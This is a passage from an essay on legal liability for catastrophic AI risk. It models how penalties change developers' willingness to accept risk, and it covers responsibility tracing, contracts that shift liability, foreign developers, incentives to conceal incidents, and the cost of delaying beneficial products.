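No court will sit after an extinction, so a penalty can influence that bet only if it arrives earlier. Suppose a developer who launches without required tests has a probability $d$ of receiving a penalty worth $F$ to him before the outcome is known. With $G$ as his gain from success and $L$ as his loss from extinction, he goes ahead when $(1-p)G-dF>pL$, or

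$$p<\frac{G-dF}{G+L}$$

If dying would be nine times as bad for a developer as success would be good, an expected penalty worth half his gain from success lowers the highest risk of death he accepts from 10% to 5%.

A short prison sentence might not be enough. Suppose the founder from earlier, who was certain to win a hundredfold rise in consumption, also faces a 10% chance of a year in prison. If he has 40 years to live and considers a year in prison half as bad as losing a year of life, the threat lowers the risk of extinction he accepts under log utility only from 26.3% to 26.2%. With γ = 2, he refuses to launch however small the risk, because the prize was already worth so little to him. The threat therefore deters the founder who was already very cautious but has almost no effect on the reckless one.

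The threat of losing his position might influence the reckless founder more. If testing would delay his success by six months, and skipping it could get him banned from the industry, then skipping it would risk everything he hoped to win just to have it slightly sooner. The threat would not help if he expected a rival to win during those six months, unless the rival faced the same rule.

### Evasion, secrecy and delay

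A victim may struggle to prove who caused the harm when one company trains a model, another builds a product from it, and a customer tells it what to do. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication, proposes tracing responsibility through five kinds of human choice: the system's objective, its training, where someone deploys it, what the user asks for, and how the companies monitor it afterwards. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* notes that this framework is not a tested method. It could help courts divide responsibility, but it can't replace missing records. Penalties for skipping a test or failing to keep records don't require a regulator to prove that the breach caused any damage.

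Companies can also pass their liability to others. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The table of contents of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* lists a title on "unconscionable" limits to liability, which suggests that the bill's sponsors expected such contracts. These contracts don't bind third parties harmed by the AI, though they may determine who ultimately compensates them. Executives often have insurance and employers who have promised to reimburse them, so a fine may cost them little unless the law forbids both.

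A company that still wanted American customers would find it harder to escape the rules by moving abroad, because lawmakers can apply them to anyone who sells in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register an agent there. But rules based on sales would not cover a model that a company only uses internally, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to such a model. They also would not restrain a Chinese developer with no American business. At a September hearing, the Republican senator Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China, according to MeriTalk. American liability rules can make American companies more careful, but they need an international counterpart if the danger depends on the most reckless developer anywhere.

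Heavy penalties may also encourage companies to hide the accidents that others most need to learn from. In the example of near-miss damages, reporting a $100 million accident could cost a company another $20 billion, while California's fine for failing to report it is at most $1 million. Even a 10% chance of keeping the accident secret would save the company an expected $2 billion. Hawley has accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its report on the Hugging Face attack, even though no such damages were at stake (CyberScoop).

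Much larger penalties for concealment would help, as would protection for employees who report it. CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the American aviation reporting system, in which pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Lawmakers would have to decide which reported incidents to forgive. Forgiving every reported accident would eliminate near-miss damages, but forgiving only those that caused no harm would preserve both the reports and most of the deterrent.

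Liability could delay useful products too. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. CSIS warns that businesses may treat an activity they can't insure as illegal. Rules that apply only to catastrophes, like those Tsalidis and Trout propose, would not affect most ordinary products.

They would not remove the problem entirely. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit will turn down some projects that society would want. For example, if a medical AI system would bring patients $100 billion of benefits and its maker $10 billion of profit, an expected liability of $20 billion would stop the project even though its benefits would exceed the expected harm. Governments could keep the liability and help fund safety research, as Trout suggests doing with the fees,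 or reward the company for the cures.
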